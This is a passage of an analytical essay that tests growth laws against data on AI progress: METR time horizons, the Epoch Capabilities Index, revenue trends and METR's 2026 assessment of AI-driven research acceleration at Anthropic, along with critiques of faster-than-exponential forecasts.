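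Kurzweil's formula predicted that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in late 2022 for about $1,600, does about 83 trillion standard 32-bit calculations per second, or about 5 × 10¹³ per $1,000. The formula's value for that date is nearly 180 times higher. Growth from the formula's 2005 value to the card's level corresponds to a doubling time of about 21 months. With the less precise 8-bit calculations that many AI systems use, the doubling time is about 16 months, still longer than the one year Kurzweil gave for 2005.

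One product is a rough guide, but a doubling time of 16 to 21 months is consistent with the steady two-year doubling of transistors on a chip. Price-performance therefore stopped accelerating soon after Kurzweil published his formula. Under both f' = f log f and f' = f², the growth rate cannot fall as the level rises, so neither law describes this series after 2005 unless its constants changed.

### METR's time horizons

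METR estimates time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time) from a set of software tasks. In January 2026 it enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend. The table gives the doubling times from *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), with an uncertainty interval for one of them.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
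|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

According to Akimov in *AGI Progress Journal*, a refit the next month gave a doubling time of 123 days since 2023. Growth appears to have accelerated, but the periods overlap and the choice of tasks affects the result. The new tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which makes the trend steeper. METR also had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

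Comparing three models gives a clearer test, because the intervals between their releases don't overlap. On the new tasks, the time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The average doubling time was 174 days in the first interval and 113 days in the second. However, METR's uncertainty interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. At 170 minutes, the second doubling time would be 182 days, and growth would not have accelerated.

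Even these rough data rule out f' = k f² for the time horizon. Under that law, 1/f falls at a constant rate. It fell from 1/3.5 to 1/60 between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and at that rate it would have reached zero, making f infinite, 44 days later, in April 2025. Even with the values in METR's intervals that most favour the law, f becomes infinite in September 2025, before the release of Opus 4.5.

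A power law with a smaller exponent is harder to exclude. One with p = 1.19 passes through all three points, as does a double exponential with k = 33% a year and c = 9 seconds. The next table extends both curves, along with an exponential that keeps the latest doubling time of 113 days.

| Time after Opus 4.5 | Exponential | Double exponential | Power law, p = 1.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 hours | 5.3 hours | 5.3 hours |
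| 4 months | 11 hours | 13 hours | 14 hours |
| 1 year | 50 hours | 106 hours | 200 hours |
| 18 months | 150 hours | 720 hours | 7,100 hours |
| about 2 years | 500 hours | 7,800 hours | no finite value |

The three curves separate clearly only at levels METR cannot yet measure. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, could work for at least 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR as saying this is at the upper end of what its tasks can measure, and METR warns that longer measurements are unreliable. The result is compatible with all three curves, though it does show fast growth. The 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, as a METR employee noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

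### Why one chart bends and another is straight

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rises roughly in a straight line over time, with a steeper slope since 2024. That line and METR's rapidly rising time-horizon curve can describe the same progress. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* cites a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that five points on the index correspond to about one doubling of the time horizon. The index therefore behaves like the logarithm of the time horizon, and its slope like the time horizon's growth rate. A doubling time of 131 days corresponds to a steady 14 points a year.

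On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth in time horizons is a straight line, and both faster laws curve upwards. Two straight segments with a bend in 2024 match none of the three laws exactly and suggest a one-time increase in the growth rate, although a gradual increase over a few years would look much the same in noisy data.

If AI feedback caused the 2024 bend in the index, AI should already have been helping researchers substantially that year. In a forum comment, Popst objects that the index accelerated at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help. He suggests that laboratories were scaling up new methods from a very low starting level, which can raise growth temporarily. The timing is good evidence against AI feedback as the cause, but it has little bearing on later acceleration.

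Time horizons could also accelerate even if the index does not, because a steady fall in mistakes per hour can make time horizons infinite without any feedback. Epoch's rule of thumb would then stop holding at high levels, where each doubling of the time horizon would correspond to fewer and fewer points on the index.

### Growth driven from outside the loop

Spending, chips and staff have all grown alongside AI capability. In Kurzweil's model with outside resources, such growth makes technology follow a double exponential even if technology has no effect on resources. An accelerating record therefore doesn't show that AI is improving AI.

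Steady growth in inputs may explain how fast time horizons grew in 2025. Ord cites estimates that more computing and better algorithms together raised effective compute twelvefold a year. Each tenfold increase adds about 15 index points, so this growth adds about 16 points a year. By Epoch's rule, the time horizon then doubles every 113 days, as it did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5. The agreement is partly luck, since both conversions are rough, and AI may have contributed to the better algorithms. Still, time horizons could have grown this fast without the feedback loop becoming any stronger.

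Investment is harder to track than compute, but revenue is an indication of what companies can spend. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. He attributes this apparent acceleration to Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold.

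Hanson's model of economic history has the same feature. Suppose one company has 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the other has 10% and grows tenfold. Total revenue then grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company's share rises, even though neither company's growth rate changes. If a company's revenue pays for its computing, the industry's total computing could accelerate for the same reason.

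### Anthropic's acceleration in 2026

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR compared the slope of Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the later slope was 1.9 times as steep (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Considering other evidence too, METR estimated that the speed of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but would not have been surprised by a true factor of 1.3 or 3.

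METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted. RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

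If the same conversions apply to Anthropic, software progress would have sped up more than the index did. With compute still growing fourfold a year, a slope 1.9 times as steep would need software efficiency to grow about 28-fold a year instead of threefold, which is roughly triple the exponential growth rate. METR has not published such a figure, and a few poorly measured training runs could change it a lot.

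Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

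Ord's objection concerns the public evidence. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-time jump. Allowing for this, he reads the scores as showing progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Rodriguez calls this a fair point about the scores, but says METR relied more on the evidence Anthropic removed. METR also repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and selections of models, and almost every version gave a roughly twofold speed-up. These checks make a statistical accident less likely, but they don't fully answer Ord, because the jump he describes would be real.

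The size of the speed-up also depends on the baseline. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate improvement. The speed-up also looks smaller when we compare Anthropic with other companies instead of with its own past, so Anthropic may partly have been catching up. But the index may miss progress at the highest levels. AI's scores on mathematics tests have not accelerated much, although AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

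The estimates have risen as new models entered the data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a later document for Haiku 5.5. METR's 1.9 is higher because it includes unreleased models. The rise could mean that the slope is still increasing, as a feedback law would predict. But each estimate is an average over the time since October 2025, and adding two or three strong models to such a short series can raise the average without further acceleration.

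### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic also measures AI's contribution directly with its R&D Automation Index, which records the share of research work that Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from almost none in early 2026 to about a quarter in August. Naam points out that Anthropic's figures show no research tasks that AI completed without people.

OpenAI's data give less support to the idea of rapid feedback. Naam, writing in September 2026, examined how often OpenAI's models completed real research tasks without human help. They succeeded 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of the year, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was similar to the average. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on three-hour tasks, but those were benchmark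 tasks.

Naam concludes that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His data are good evidence that AI systems cannot yet replace researchers, and the hyperbolic models of AI research assume that they can. But Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. A system that cannot finish a task alone can still save a researcher most of a day's work, so how well AI works alone is a poor measure of the current feedback loop.

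Staff surveys give much higher figures. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers this very weak evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of such surveys, citing the small sample, the wording and people's difficulty in estimating their own gains.

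Taken literally, 12 times the productivity for twice the speed of progress would mean that research speed grows as only about the 0.28 power of productivity. A logarithmic relationship could also fit those two figures. We would need reliable measurements at several levels of AI assistance to distinguish a logarithm from a power law.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI helps the company make as much progress in one year as it would have made in two. In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2", and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of that report. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that this determination rests on the company's expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress,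 rather than on observations of current models. The filing therefore adds little independent evidence about the growth law, and Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind the determination.

### Forecasts with shrinking doubling times

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, built faster-than-exponential growth into its forecasts. In one version of its model for time horizons, each doubling takes about 10% less time than the last. All the doublings together then take only about ten times as long as the first, so the time horizon becomes infinite at a finite date, as it would under the power law f' = f^p with p = 1.15.

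Its defenders can point out that an expert human may have no maximum task length. If so, an AI system that reaches human level at some finite date must have an infinite time horizon by then. This is a reasonable argument about METR's measure, but it doesn't show that research will accelerate.

Critics object that the assumption determines the forecast almost regardless of the starting point. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and the target is a task that takes a person 167 hours, or a month of full-time work. AI would reach that target in about 22 months from a time horizon of one hour, and in about 35 months from a time horizon of one second. Starting with a time horizon 3,600 times shorter therefore delays the result by only 13 months, compared with about four years if the doubling time stayed at four months. The forecast depends far more on the first doubling time and the 10%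 reduction than on the level of current systems, and the reduction is very hard to estimate from METR's data.

According to Naam, the scenario forecast that AI would succeed at 80% of 11-hour tasks by July 2026. Epoch's rule gives about the same task length for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, but that estimate is extrapolated from benchmark scores, so the agreement doesn't confirm the forecast. Naam finds that the forecast task length is about 44 times longer than what OpenAI's systems manage in real research, although those tasks differ from METR's.

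### What another year of data could separate

METR's result shows roughly how precise such measurements need to be. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's finding that Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as in the two years to October 2025. If we treat Anthropic's index as the logarithm of a capability, its slope is that capability's growth rate. We can then fit each growth law to the ratio of the growth rates in these two periods and calculate what it predicts for the year to October 2027. In the table, a pace of 1 is the average pace before October 2025.

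| Pace in the past year | Next year, if growth stays exponential | Next year, double exponential | Next year, power law | Blow-up under the power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (Ord's reading) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 | in about 3 years |
| 1.9 (METR's estimate) | 1.9 | 3.0 | 6.1 | in 14 months |
| 2.8 (top of METR's interval) | 2.8 | 5.8 | no finite value | in 5 months |

The power-law columns hold for every p above 1, including f' = f², because the growth rate under all these laws depends only on the time left before t*. The columns assume that feedback caused the whole speed-up and will continue in the same form, so they are not forecasts.

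If the true speed-up is 1.9, one more year of data could distinguish the laws even if the uncertainty interval stays as wide as it is now. If it is 1.4, the double exponential and the power law will differ by less than 10% next year, and no current benchmark measures the pace of AI progress that precisely. Telling them apart would take at least another year, and in that time computing, staff and the choice of benchmarks could all change the slope for reasons unrelated to feedback.

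Extending the records would also require harder tests and regular access to unreleased models. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. It warns that an intelligence explosion may therefore be hard to detect or rule out in advance.
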